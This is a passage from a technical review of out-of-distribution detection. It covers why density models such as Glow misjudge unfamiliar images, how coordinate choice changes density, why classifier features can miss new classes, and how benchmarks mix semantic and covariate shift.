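Kirichenko and colleagues trace the small penalty to the design of the network. Each layer of a flow like Glow keeps some pixel values fixed and uses them to predict the rest, and accurate predictions give the image a high density. In a common design, the fixed pixels form a checkerboard, so every predicted pixel is next to fixed ones. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so copying them works on almost any image, and a flow trained only on clothing could predict the pixels of digits just as easily.

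They also tried hiding the whole top or bottom half of the image, which should have prevented this. The first layer predicted the hidden half badly, but the next layers predicted it almost perfectly, even for digits. The first layer had encoded the top half of the image in the values it passed on for the bottom half, and the second layer decoded those values.

Restricting the size of the networks inside the layers made the flow better at detecting digits. A flow could also learn to give one dataset high densities and another low ones when trained explicitly to do so. Flows evidently have the capacity to separate the datasets, but ordinary training doesn't lead them to.

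Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, found further evidence that the choice of model matters. They trained four density models without convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, and tested them on the same clothing and digits:

| Model trained on Fashion-MNIST | Mean log density of clothing | AUROC against MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal distribution with full covariance | 294 | 0.865 |
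| Small masked autoregressive flow | 613 | 0.918 |
| Large masked autoregressive flow | 1,749 | 0.735 |
| Block neural autoregressive flow | 1,906 | 0.50 |

The digits are equally simple in every row, so complexity alone can't determine the outcome. The two models that fit the clothing best were also the worst detectors, which suggests that better density models alone won't solve the problem.

The plain normal distribution separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly. The average log density was 5,060 for CIFAR-10 photographs and −199,300 for SVHN's images of house numbers. A gap this large must come from directions in which CIFAR-10 images hardly vary, and it may reflect how each dataset was processed more than what the pictures show.

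### Is the model wrong, or the idea?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to the models. They think it reasonable to assume that house numbers lie outside the support of CIFAR-10, although they admit that nobody can test this. If so, every house number has a true density of zero, and a threshold on the true density would separate the two sets perfectly, without any need for typical sets.

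A very small error in a density model can prevent it from finding the boundary. Suppose there are a million possible familiar images, all equally likely, and 100 unfamiliar ones with a true probability of zero. If a model mistakenly assigns one ten-thousandth of the total probability to the unfamiliar images, split evenly, each of them has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than any familiar image. Someone who judged the model by its fit or its samples would miss the error, because the average log probability of familiar images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8156, and only one generated image in 10,000 is unfamiliar.

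Ordinary training does little to prevent such errors. It maximises the density that the model assigns to the training images, so it penalises the model heavily for giving a training image almost no density but hardly at all for spreading a little probability elsewhere. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, although values near 0 are very rare in the data. This would happen if the data formed two clusters around −1 and 1, and the model's density would then be highest in the gap between them.

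According to Montazeran and Köthe's summary, Kamkari and colleagues (2024) describe the error geometrically. A model can assign a very high density to a region so thin that few of its samples fall there. Suppose it spreads 99.9% of its probability evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and the other 0.1% evenly over a separate strip 1 long and 0.0001 wide. The density is about 1 in the square and 10 on the strip, but only one sample in a thousand comes from the strip. Kamkari and colleagues detect such regions by their local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an input can vary. They accept an input only if both its density and its local dimension are high. Unlike the batch test, this can flag a single image whose density is misleadingly high.

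*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes a generalised typicality test that works well on the earlier dataset pairs, and concludes that the models' failure on those pairs is not clear evidence of bad densities. Zhang and colleagues reply that such a test would work whether or not the models were wrong. If a model mistakenly gives images of house numbers very high densities, those densities are still unusual, and a test for unusual values will detect them.

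Zhang and colleagues also think that the typical set is an arbitrary place to draw the boundary. For example, if 100 independent digits are each 1 with probability 75% and 0 otherwise, the typical set consists of strings with about 75 ones, so it excludes the string of 100 ones. But that string is $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, times as likely as any particular string with exactly 75 ones. Replacing one of those strings with it would make the set slightly more probable without changing its size.

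This is correct but may not matter much in practice. A broken sensor could realistically output only ones, but not the same typical string every time. Whether to reject the string of ones depends on what else could have produced it, and the training distribution doesn't contain that information.

Zhang and colleagues' case against overlapping supports is weaker than their example of small errors. They point out that overlap would make perfect detection impossible, but the unavoidable error could be far too small to notice. Some overlap is also real, as with the letter O and the digit 0. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, though, their account seems more likely to be right. Just and Ghosal trained a tiny classifier that used only 30 numbers per image and correctly classified 99.1% of the SVHN house numbers and 95.6% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. This result gives no sign that the house numbers lie in the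 middle of the photographs, though it doesn't prove that the supports are disjoint.

### The same data in different coordinates

Knowing the exact density would not solve a problem that Le Lan and Dinh raised in 2020, which is that density depends on the coordinates we use to describe the data. An invertible change of coordinates can change which inputs have low density without losing any information.

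Suppose each image is a single brightness $x$ between 0 and 1, with density $2x$. Dark images are rare. We could just as well record $x^2$ or $x^4$, since either one determines $x$. To get the new density, we divide the old one by the rate at which the new coordinate changes:

$$p_{x^2} = \frac{2x}{2x} = 1, \qquad p_{x^4} = \frac{2x}{4x^3} = \frac{1}{2x^2}$$

| Brightness $x$ | Density using $x$ | Density using $x^2$ | Density using $x^4$ |
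| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

A detector that rejects the 5% of images with the lowest density will reject those darker than 0.22 if it uses $x$, and those brighter than 0.97 if it uses $x^4$. If it uses $x^2$, every image has the same density, so density can't determine which to reject. These results differ even though all three densities are exactly right. Both $x$ and $x^2$ are natural ways to record brightness, because image files usually store something close to the square root of the light's intensity. Montazeran and Köthe give the example of describing colours by red, green and blue or by hue, saturation and value.

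Zhang and colleagues answer that a point outside the support has zero density in every coordinate system. A perfect detector would therefore reject a K in any coordinates, but the argument doesn't cover unusual inputs inside the support, such as a badly written 7. It also doesn't cover Glow, which gives every possible image positive density, so a change of coordinates can move a K above a 7 in Glow's ranking.

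Dividing by a second density solves the coordinate problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. But choosing the second density amounts to guessing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

Some such guess is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, any single score completely misses some changes in the distribution. In their example, familiar inputs follow a standard normal distribution in two dimensions. The OOD inputs are the same, except that the second coordinate changes sign whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. This doesn't change any point's distance from the origin, so the densities have the same distribution in both groups. The true density therefore has an AUROC of 0.5, and the typicality test does no better. A score based on whether the signs agree would reach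 0.75.

### What density and confidence each detect in text

Density models detect some shifts well. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora et al., 2021) compared density with classifier confidence on pairs of English datasets. Some pairs had a semantic shift and the others had a background shift, which is a form of covariate shift. In a background shift, the subject or style changes but the task does not, for example from film reviews to reviews of businesses.

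For density, they trained the language model GPT-2 on the familiar texts and measured how well it predicted each word. For confidence, they trained a classifier of similar size, RoBERTa, and took its maximum softmax probability. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Shift | Density | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News, five topics | News, 36 other topics | Semantic | 60.2% | 78.9% |
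| Wikipedia, four classes | Wikipedia, ten other classes | Semantic | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 77.9% | 67.1% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | Background | 68.0% | 76.5% |

Confidence was better on both semantic shifts. Density was better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, with an average AUROC of 87.9% compared with 67.4% for confidence. The exception, in the last row, isn't a pure background shift because the label sets also differ slightly. There are only two semantic pairs, but the pattern makes sense because a classifier learns to ignore whatever doesn't help it choose a label, while a density model has to account for every word, and most words have little to do with the class.

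A simulation by Arora and colleagues suggests that model error isn't the whole reason. They generated inputs with 200 coordinates, 160 of them unrelated to the class, and used the exact density and the exact classifier. Confidence was still better at detecting large semantic shifts, and density was better at detecting large background shifts. Random variation in the 160 background coordinates can hide a change in the class, just as it did for distance.

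High AUROC isn't always desirable, however. The film-review classifier labeled 94.4% of the business reviews correctly, slightly more than the 93.8% for film reviews. A density detector with an AUROC of 98.7% would reject many business reviews that the classifier would label correctly. The classifier's confidence barely separated the two kinds of review, but there was little reason to separate them here.

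Language models have a problem similar to the one image models have with house numbers. Arora and colleagues found that repetition makes a text much more probable under the model, so a density detector can easily misclassify unfamiliar repetitive text as in-distribution. Like a smooth image, repetitive text is easy to predict even when it is unfamiliar.

### Newer generative detectors

Since density models respond so strongly to fine detail, one can use them to detect shifts in it. Viviers and colleagues trained a small flow to model only the high-frequency part of an image, given the low-frequency part. They report that it accurately detects noise and other degradations added to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. This approach is suited to detecting faults in a camera, but not to detecting when a digit classifier is shown a letter.

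Montazeran and Köthe keep the whole image but replace the density with a gradient, which measures how strongly the model's parameters would have to change to fit the new image better. They report nearly perfect AUROCs for almost all their dataset pairs, and find that a Glow model stopped early in training usually did at least as well as a fully trained one. Their pairs include CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which differ in both class and appearance, so a nearly perfect score on that pair doesn't show whether the gradient responds to class or to appearance.

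A detector can also use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The detector adds noise to an input, uses the model to remove it, and measures how much the result differs from the input. A model trained on digits should restore a noisy 7 better than a noisy K. In 2026, Jaziri and colleagues extended this method with DISC, which repeats the comparison at many noise levels and with several measures, including differences in pixels, structure and texture. DISC keeps all the results instead of reducing them to a single number.

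For ordinary detection, DISC's advantage depends on the dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, DISC averaged an AUROC of 0.826, above a simpler diffusion detector (0.753) but below the Mahalanobis score (0.842). With ImageNet, it averaged 0.740, compared with 0.653 for the best classifier-based detector. These averages mix covariate and semantic shift. The CIFAR-10 tests include photographs flipped left to right or partly blacked out, which still show known classes, as well as butterflies and digits, which are new classes. The averages therefore can't show how well DISC detects new classes, and they rise when it flags a flipped photograph that a good classifier should accept.

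DISC was more useful for telling shifts apart. Jaziri and colleagues trained a small network to identify which of five kinds of unfamiliar image it was given. On CIFAR-10, the network was right 71.3% of the time with DISC's measurements and at most 52.9% with any single ordinary score. But combining all the ordinary scores gave 70.8%, so most of the advantage came from using many measurements rather than from diffusion. On ImageNet, DISC reached 62.0% and the combined scores only 33.7%, which is stronger evidence for the diffusion model. But training the network required examples of every kind of shift, which a density model was supposed to make unnecessary.

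## Why can a trained classifier's features miss a new class?

A trained classifier's features can miss a new class because training tends to discard whatever doesn't help to tell the known classes apart, and the new class may differ from them in something it discarded. This discarding is also why the features look more useful than a density model for finding new classes, since it can remove irrelevant variation.

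Suppose a network is trained only to tell 0s from 1s. A 0 is wide and has a loop, and a 1 is narrow and has none. Either property separates the training digits perfectly, so the network may learn only one of them. A K is wide but has no loop, so it resembles a 0 if the network measures only width and a 1 if it measures only loops. The K stands out only if the network measures both, because no training digit combines width with the lack of a loop.

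### Directions that the classes do not use

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that the inputs of class $i$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and a variance of 1 in every direction. The semantic difference space $S$ contains every direction that can be built from the differences between the class means:

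$$S = \operatorname{span}\{\mu_1 - \mu_2, \dots, \mu_{k-1} - \mu_k\}$$

With $k$ classes, $S$ has at most $k - 1$ dimensions. For ten digits and 784 pixels, $S$ has at most 9 dimensions, which leaves at least 775 outside it. Long and colleagues call these remaining dimensions the covariate space, but a new class may well differ from the known ones only in those dimensions.

Their theorem concerns two groups of inputs whose means differ only outside $S$. A linear classifier trained on the known classes gives both groups the same distribution of outputs, however far apart their means are. If one group is a known class and the other is a new one, a detector that uses only these outputs has an AUROC of 0.5.

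The proof rotates the coordinates so that the first few span $S$. In each remaining coordinate $x_j$, all the classes have the same mean, so $x_j$ carries no information about the label. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight connecting $x_j$ to the logit of class $i$, and $p_i$ the predicted probability of that class. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared weights. If the classes are equally common and each $p_i$ averages $1/k$, the slope of the total loss is

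$$\frac{\partial \text{Loss}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \operatorname{Cov}(p_i, x_j) + \lambda W_{ij}$$

Long and colleagues assume that the covariance has the same sign as the weight, because a positive weight should make $p_i$ rise with $x_j$. Both terms then push the weight towards zero at every step, until $x_j$ no longer affects the output.

That assumption can fail for a single class, because $x_j$ may raise another class's logit more. But the proof works without it, because the terms $W_{ij}\operatorname{Cov}(p_i, x_j)$ can't be negative when summed over all the classes. The weights attached to $x_j$ therefore still shrink to zero as a group.

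Long and colleagues tested the theorem in four dimensions. Their four known classes had means of (2, 2, 2, 2), (2, −2, 2, 2), (−2, 2, 2, 2) and (−2, −2, 2, 2), so $S$ consists of the first two coordinates. They rotated all the data at random, which hid this layout from the classifier. They compared new classes with the first known class using maximum softmax probability, energy and GradNorm (a score based on the size of a gradient). An ideal detector, given both distributions, would have an AUROC of $\Phi(r/\sqrt{2})$, where $r$ is the distance between their means.

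| Mean of the new class | Differs inside $S$? | Ideal AUROC | AUROC of the three scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | No | 50% | 49.5–51.6% |
| (2, 2, −2, 2) | No | 99.8% | 50.2–51.4% |
| (2, 2, −2, −2) | No | over 99.9% | 50.4–50.5% |
| (0, 2, 2, 2) | Yes | 92.1% | 73.8–78.4% |
| (0, 2, −2, 2) | Yes | 99.9% | 73.2–78.6% |
| (0, 2, −2, −2) | Yes | over 99.9% | 73.7–79.5% |

The first row is a control, in which the "new" class is identical to the known one. In the third row, the two classes hardly overlap, yet the scores are no better than in the control.

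The last three classes are easier to detect because their means lie halfway between two known classes, which often makes the classifier unsure. But a new class can differ inside $S$ without making the classifier unsure. For example, a class with a mean of (4, 4, 2, 2) would lie beyond the first known class, and the classifier would be even more confident about it than about familiar inputs.

### How much of this applies to real networks

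This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the coordinates vary independently. If the noise in an uninformative coordinate is correlated with the noise in an informative one, a good classifier uses the uninformative coordinate to cancel some of the noise in the informative one. Its output then depends on a direction outside $S$. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so a real classifier will react to some of the 775 dimensions.

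Long and colleagues also prove a version for nonlinear models. As the training loss approaches zero, the output becomes insensitive to any input variable irrelevant to the labels. They assume that the input variables are independent and that the model's slope in the irrelevant variable is constant over the region in question. The result applies only to values that the training data cover, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a K whose pixels fall outside that range. They describe it as a conceptual extension of the linear case.

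Part of the argument holds without these assumptions. The last layer of an ordinary classifier is linear, and softmax depends only on the differences between its logits. Ten classes give at most nine independent differences, so if the network has 512 features, the feature vector can move in at least 503 dimensions without changing the softmax probabilities. Maximum logit and energy can detect movement in one more dimension because they also depend on the overall level of the logits.

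Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores can use all 512 features, but they still depend on what the earlier layers have kept.

### Merging the breeds of dog

Long and colleagues changed what a network keeps by changing its labels. They took 100 of the dog breeds in ImageNet-1K and trained one ResNet-50 network to tell them apart. For a second network, they merged the 100 breeds into a single class, "dog", and added 99 classes of other things. They then tested 15 detectors on 26 unseen breeds and on 20 unseen classes that were not dogs:

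| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, breeds merged | AUROC, breeds separate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unseen breeds | 50.0–53.0% | 58.9–76.5% |
| Other objects | 61.5–81.7% | 93.4–98.0% |

When the breeds were merged, no detector could distinguish an unseen breed from a familiar one. The two networks had also trained on different images. Long and colleagues avoided that difference in another experiment by training networks on the same pictures, which showed 300 kinds of object in five artistic styles. Networks trained to name the objects detected new objects with AUROCs between 63.1% and 75.8%, compared with 49.3% to 52.4% for networks trained to name the styles.

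Surprisingly, the network that detected other objects best (second row of the table) had been trained only on images of dogs. Long and colleagues suggest that an object with no breed information is easy to tell from a dog. The task may also be easier when all the familiar images show dogs. Either way, a network can detect that an object is unusual without having a class for it.

Long and colleagues conclude that a benchmark should treat an unseen breed as OOD only if the training labels separate breeds. That seems right for dogs, since a husky is a dog and the merged network labels it correctly. But it would be a bad rule for deciding what a detector should find. If a hospital needs to identify a rare form of prostate cancer, and its model learned only the label "prostate cancer", the model's failure to identify that form is a reason to change the training labels.

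### Missing from the features, or hard to find in them?

A feature-based detector can fail because its features don't contain the difference between old and new classes, or because they contain it and its score doesn't use it. Li and colleagues measured both problems on four networks trained on ImageNet-1K.

For the first problem, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones, then tested it on new images from the same two sources. A real detector has no unfamiliar examples to learn from, so they treat the oracle's AUROC as the highest that any feature-based detector could achieve. Even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from difficult sets such as ImageNet-OOD, and they call the error that remains irreducible error.

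For the second, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 leading components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches, it nearly closed the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

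Irrelevant features therefore dilute the signal, much as irrelevant coordinates do in the earlier calculation. But choosing the right components required access to the unfamiliar images. The 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made one of the vision transformers worse at detecting pictures of textures and plants. An engineer who doesn't know which new classes will appear can't choose the components in advance.

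Li and colleagues show the first problem most clearly with a ResNet-18 network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network labelled 95% of images correctly. When they gave it images of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. A classifier can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without any of the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

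Calling the oracle's errors "irreducible" is slightly too strong, because the oracle is linear and uses only the last layer of features. Long and colleagues ran a similar test with a ResNet-50 network and found that a small nonlinear classifier did somewhat better than a linear one. On NINCO, the benchmark whose makers checked every image, the nonlinear classifier's AUROC was 96.2%, compared with 93.6% for the linear one. The best of the ten detectors they tested there reached only 85.2%. Most of that shortfall came from the detectors, since the features contained enough information to do much better.

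These classifiers can also make the features look better than they are, because they learn what the particular unfamiliar images look like. On SSB-hard, a set of other ImageNet-21K classes, the linear classifier reached 96.8% and the best detector 77.2%. Yet Bitterwolf and colleagues counted a known class in 41.6% of the benchmark's images. If those images looked like ordinary ImageNet photographs, no detector could exceed about 79%. The linear classifier probably learned which kinds of scene were common in SSB-hard, such as divers underwater, and a detector has no such information beforehand.

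### Unsure which class, or unsure whether any class

Doubt about the label is a poor sign of a new class, as the sloppy digit between a 4 and a 9 showed. Li and colleagues measured how badly it misleads scores based on the logits. They compared ImageNet-OOD with only the many ordinary ImageNet photographs that show objects from several of its classes, which a classifier has good reason to be unsure about. Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty had AUROCs of only about 0.6. The networks made the opposite mistake with pictures of stripes, which belong to none of the classes. They were about as confident on these as on familiar images, and the AUROC was close to chance. In a smaller test, a network trained to separate cars from trucks was as confident about dogs as about trucks.

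Maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5% across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, so the detectors accepted about two thirds of the unfamiliar images.

Li and colleagues report similar failures in text, but these are harder to interpret. They used a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, the FPR95 was at least 95%. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so if the model classifies these pairs correctly, it should accept them, and doing so is no evidence that it would miss a new class.

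### Hybrid scores, outliers, ensembles and larger models

Li and colleagues then tested the usual remedies, the simplest of which combines a feature score with a logit score so that each might detect what the other misses. Adding the Mahalanobis score to maximum softmax probability helped some networks detect textures, but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or the plant pictures. ViM, a more sophisticated combination, wasn't consistently better than its component scores either. Neither method can help when the features of old and new classes coincide, because the logits are computed from the same features.

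Outlier exposure does add information. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 and also trained it to give uncertain predictions on a separate collection of photographs. The network became better at detecting most of the new classes they tested, although not MNIST digits. But its accuracy on altered or newly collected pictures of the known classes fell by more than 10%. By this measure, it gained sensitivity to semantic shift partly by losing robustness to covariate shift.

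In another experiment, the network had an extra class for everything unfamiliar. The known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples for the extra class were cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but it often failed to put hamsters and mice there.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data. If they disagree about an input, the training data may not be enough to determine how to classify it. This is called epistemic uncertainty, as opposed to the uncertainty that remains when an image is ambiguous. Li and colleagues object to using epistemic uncertainty to detect new classes because it shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited training images of digits, it would vanish, even though letters would still be new to the networks.

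They illustrated this with a statistical approximation to the uncertainty in a network's last layer. As the training set grew, the uncertainty shrank, and detection fell to about the level of a single network.

This is convincing for the last layer, where enough data can determine every weight, but less so for an ensemble of whole networks. In the example of the 0s and 1s, one network can measure width and another can detect loops. Both will classify every training digit correctly, but they will disagree about a K. Even unlimited data would force them to agree only on digits. The last-layer experiment doesn't test whether real ensembles differ enough for their disagreement to help detect a new class.

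Detection improved only slowly as models grew larger. The largest model that Li and colleagues tested, ViT-G/14, was trained without labels on a huge collection of web images. On ImageNet-OOD, maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 56.2% with this model and 77.4% with a ResNet-50. The oracle's AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect, and the best detector did worse than the oracle.

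### Confidence far from all training data

In the cases so far, a new class gets high confidence because its features resemble those of a known class. A classifier can also be highly confident about inputs that resemble nothing in its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

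Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves away from the origin along a straight line. After crossing finitely many regions, it enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is

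$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, v_k^\top x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants for that region. Unless two classes have identical $v_k$, one logit almost always grows faster than the others. Its lead increases in proportion to $\alpha$, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

With two classes and a lead of $0.4\alpha$, for example, the confidence is 60% at $\alpha = 1$, 98% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 25$. The confidence rises because the network extends a straight line fitted to the training data, not because it has more information about the input.

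Some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, become less confident far from the training data. Each logit in such a network is a weighted sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training points. Far from all of these points, every logit is close to zero, so with $K$ classes the confidence falls to about $1/K$.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and brightness can't be scaled up indefinitely. The theorem matters more for measurements without such limits, like a sensor reading recorded in the wrong units. Images whose pixels are far from the training data also don't always get high confidence. For example, Bitterwolf and colleagues' plain digit network detected random noise far more reliably than letters.

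The theorem is also about confidence. The feature vector of a ReLU network usually moves away in a straight line too, so a detector that measures distance in feature space would reject most of these inputs. Hein and colleagues' remedy was ACET, a training method that originally used random noise as the unfamiliar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues later tested it with photographs.

### Better classifiers often detect new classes better

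Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from familiar classes while flagging those from new ones. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that making a classifier better at separating its own classes usually helps it with new ones too, even though it may keep only the information it needs to separate the classes it knows.

Vaze and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in each of several standard datasets and used the remaining classes as new ones. For MNIST, they trained on six digits and tested on the other four. Across the datasets, accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for detecting the new ones. Some of this correlation may only reflect that MNIST is easy and photographs are hard on both tasks. But they also compared different networks trained on the same dataset, ImageNet-1K, where this explanation doesn't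 apply. The correlation was 0.88 for 1,000 new classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for 1,000 that did not. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both sets of new classes.

They also improved accuracy deliberately, with longer training, more varied alterations of the training images and other standard techniques, and detection improved too. The resulting classifier, with maximum logit as its score, achieved the best published results on four of six benchmarks.

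Their theoretical explanation is weaker than their experiments because it relies on calibration, which is defined only on inputs from the known classes. A calibrated classifier is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. They argue that a more accurate classifier should be better calibrated, so its low confidence should be a better sign of a new class. But a classifier can be perfectly calibrated on digits and still give every image of the letter K a confidence of 99%.

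A more likely explanation is that hard classification tasks need many features. Two properties were enough to describe the 0s and 1s, but separating 1,000 classes of photograph takes far more, and some of those features will also differ for a new class. In Long and colleagues' linear model, the number of visible directions grows with the number of classes. They found support for this when they replaced ImageNet-1K's labels with broader categories and kept the images the same, which made detection worse overall.

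Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with 54 networks and found a nearly linear relation between accuracy and AUROC, but only up to about 75% accuracy. Above that, networks with similar accuracy differed considerably in how well they detected ImageNet-OOD. The best detectors had first trained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the "new" classes in ImageNet-OOD. Vaze and colleagues also found that a vision transformer departed from their trend after training on some of the supposedly unseen classes.

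This is still useful to an engineer, because a network trained on thousands of extra classes is more likely to have features for whatever input it receives. The network that recognised fur seals, for example, did so because it had a class for them. But this doesn't show that a classifier can detect a class unlike any it was trained on.

Li and colleagues are right that training on known classes doesn't guarantee features that can detect a new one, and their cats and dogs example shows how badly this can fail with only three classes. But they go too far in calling the whole approach fundamentally flawed. When the known classes are many and varied, the features usually contain much of what a detector needs, and better training tends to add more. We still can't tell from the known classes which of those features will matter for the next new class.

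### Earlier layers and sparse features

A network's early layers retain more information about the image, so they may still contain differences that the last layer has lost. Evidence is mixed on whether detectors can use these differences.

*Catalyst* (2026) describes a detector that uses statistics of a network's activations. In the first three stages of a ResNet-50, these statistics overlapped heavily for familiar and unfamiliar images, and only the last stage's statistics separated the two groups well. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports that most architectures detected unfamiliar images best at or near the final layer, and that switching to any single earlier layer brought at most small, inconsistent gains.

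Results can differ for medical images. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) reports tests of a model trained to match medical images with text. The early layers gave the best results for microscope images of tissue, probably because the relevant differences are in fine texture.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz et al., 2026) presents SAID, a detector that combines several of the classifier's layers. For each layer, SAID trains a sparse autoencoder on familiar images only. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-encodes a layer's activations as a list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can rebuild the activations. Ideally, each number stands for one recognisable pattern in the image. At each layer, SAID compares a new image's list with the average list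 for the class the classifier predicts. It then averages the similarity over the layers.

They compared SAID with seven other detectors, using ImageNet-1K as the familiar data. The "best other" columns show whichever of the seven did best on each dataset:

| Unfamiliar images | Vision transformer: best other | SAID | ResNet-50: best other | SAID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSB-hard | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.5% | 64.3% |
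| NINCO | 87.2% | 87.3% | 81.9% | 78.4% |
| Textures | 92.5% | 95.3% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| MNIST digits | 94.7% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 95.0% | 98.2% | 97.9% | 99.6% |
| COVID-19 medical scans | 96.1% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 97.6% |

SAID had the highest average AUROC on both networks. With the vision transformer, its average over eight sets of new classes was 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the next best detector. But nearly all of its gains came from images that look nothing like ImageNet photographs. On SSB-hard and NINCO, which contain photographs of new but similar things, it gained almost nothing with the vision transformer, and with the ResNet-50 it was clearly worse than the best alternative.

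Karmacharya and colleagues also tested the layers one at a time. Textures were easiest to detect in earlier layers, but NINCO's new classes were easiest to detect in the last layer. Earlier layers preserve more information about the image, but much of that information has nothing to do with its class. Sparse features make it easier to see what a detector responds to, but they haven't yet made detectors much better at finding new classes that resemble the old ones.

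## Do detectors respond to new classes or to changed appearance?

Detectors respond to both, and a large change in appearance often lowers a detector's score more than a new class does. Most benchmarks can't separate the two effects, because their unfamiliar images differ from the training images in both class and appearance. When a detector trained on ImageNet photographs rejects MNIST digits, it may be reacting to the new classes or only to the pale strokes on a black background. To test the effects separately, researchers need images of new classes that look like the training images and images of known classes that look different.

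### Photographs, sketches and doodles

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) separated semantic from covariate shift using DomainNet, a collection of images that shows the same 345 classes in several styles. They trained a ResNet-34 network on photographs of 173 classes. They used photographs of the other 172 classes as a semantic shift with little change in style, and sketches of the first 173 as a covariate shift.

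They compared four detectors, without tuning any of them on unfamiliar images. Two were maximum softmax probability and a Mahalanobis score summed over the network's layers. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax and slightly alters each image to raise its score. DeConf-C, their own method, splits each logit into a numerator for that class and a denominator shared by all classes, and uses the largest numerator as the score. These are some of the AUROCs:

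| Test images | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs, new classes | 75.1% | 69.9% | 53.6% | 69.8% |
| Sketches, known classes | 75.5% | 80.7% | 59.5% | 84.5% |
| Sketches, new classes | 81.8% | 85.7% | 60.4% | 89.1% |
| Doodles, known classes | 78.8% | 96.4% | 67.4% | 96.9% |
| Doodles, new classes | 80.5% | 96.9% | 66.1% | 97.4% |

Photographs of new classes were the hardest to detect with all four scores, though with maximum softmax probability, sketches of known classes were almost as hard. Once the style had changed, changing the class as well made little difference. DeConf-C reached 97.4% on doodles of new classes and 96.9% on doodles of known classes, so the 97.4% doesn't show that it detects new classes well.

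The table also gives a rough idea of what happens when sketches of known classes compete with photographs of new ones. If each group's scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the probability that a known sketch outscores a new photograph is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.698) - \Phi^{-1}(0.845)\right) \approx 0.31$$

for DeConf-C, and about 0.5 for maximum softmax probability. A DeConf-C threshold strict enough to reject most new classes would therefore reject even more of the sketches.

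Hsu and colleagues counted every group in the table as OOD, so they treated a high AUROC on sketches of known classes as a success. They also split the classes by index number, without regard to similarity, so some new classes may closely resemble known ones.

### Counting altered digits as in-distribution

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) reversed this scoring in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They count altered images of known classes as ID because a classifier should generalise to new appearances, so a detector loses points for rejecting these images. They call this full-spectrum detection.

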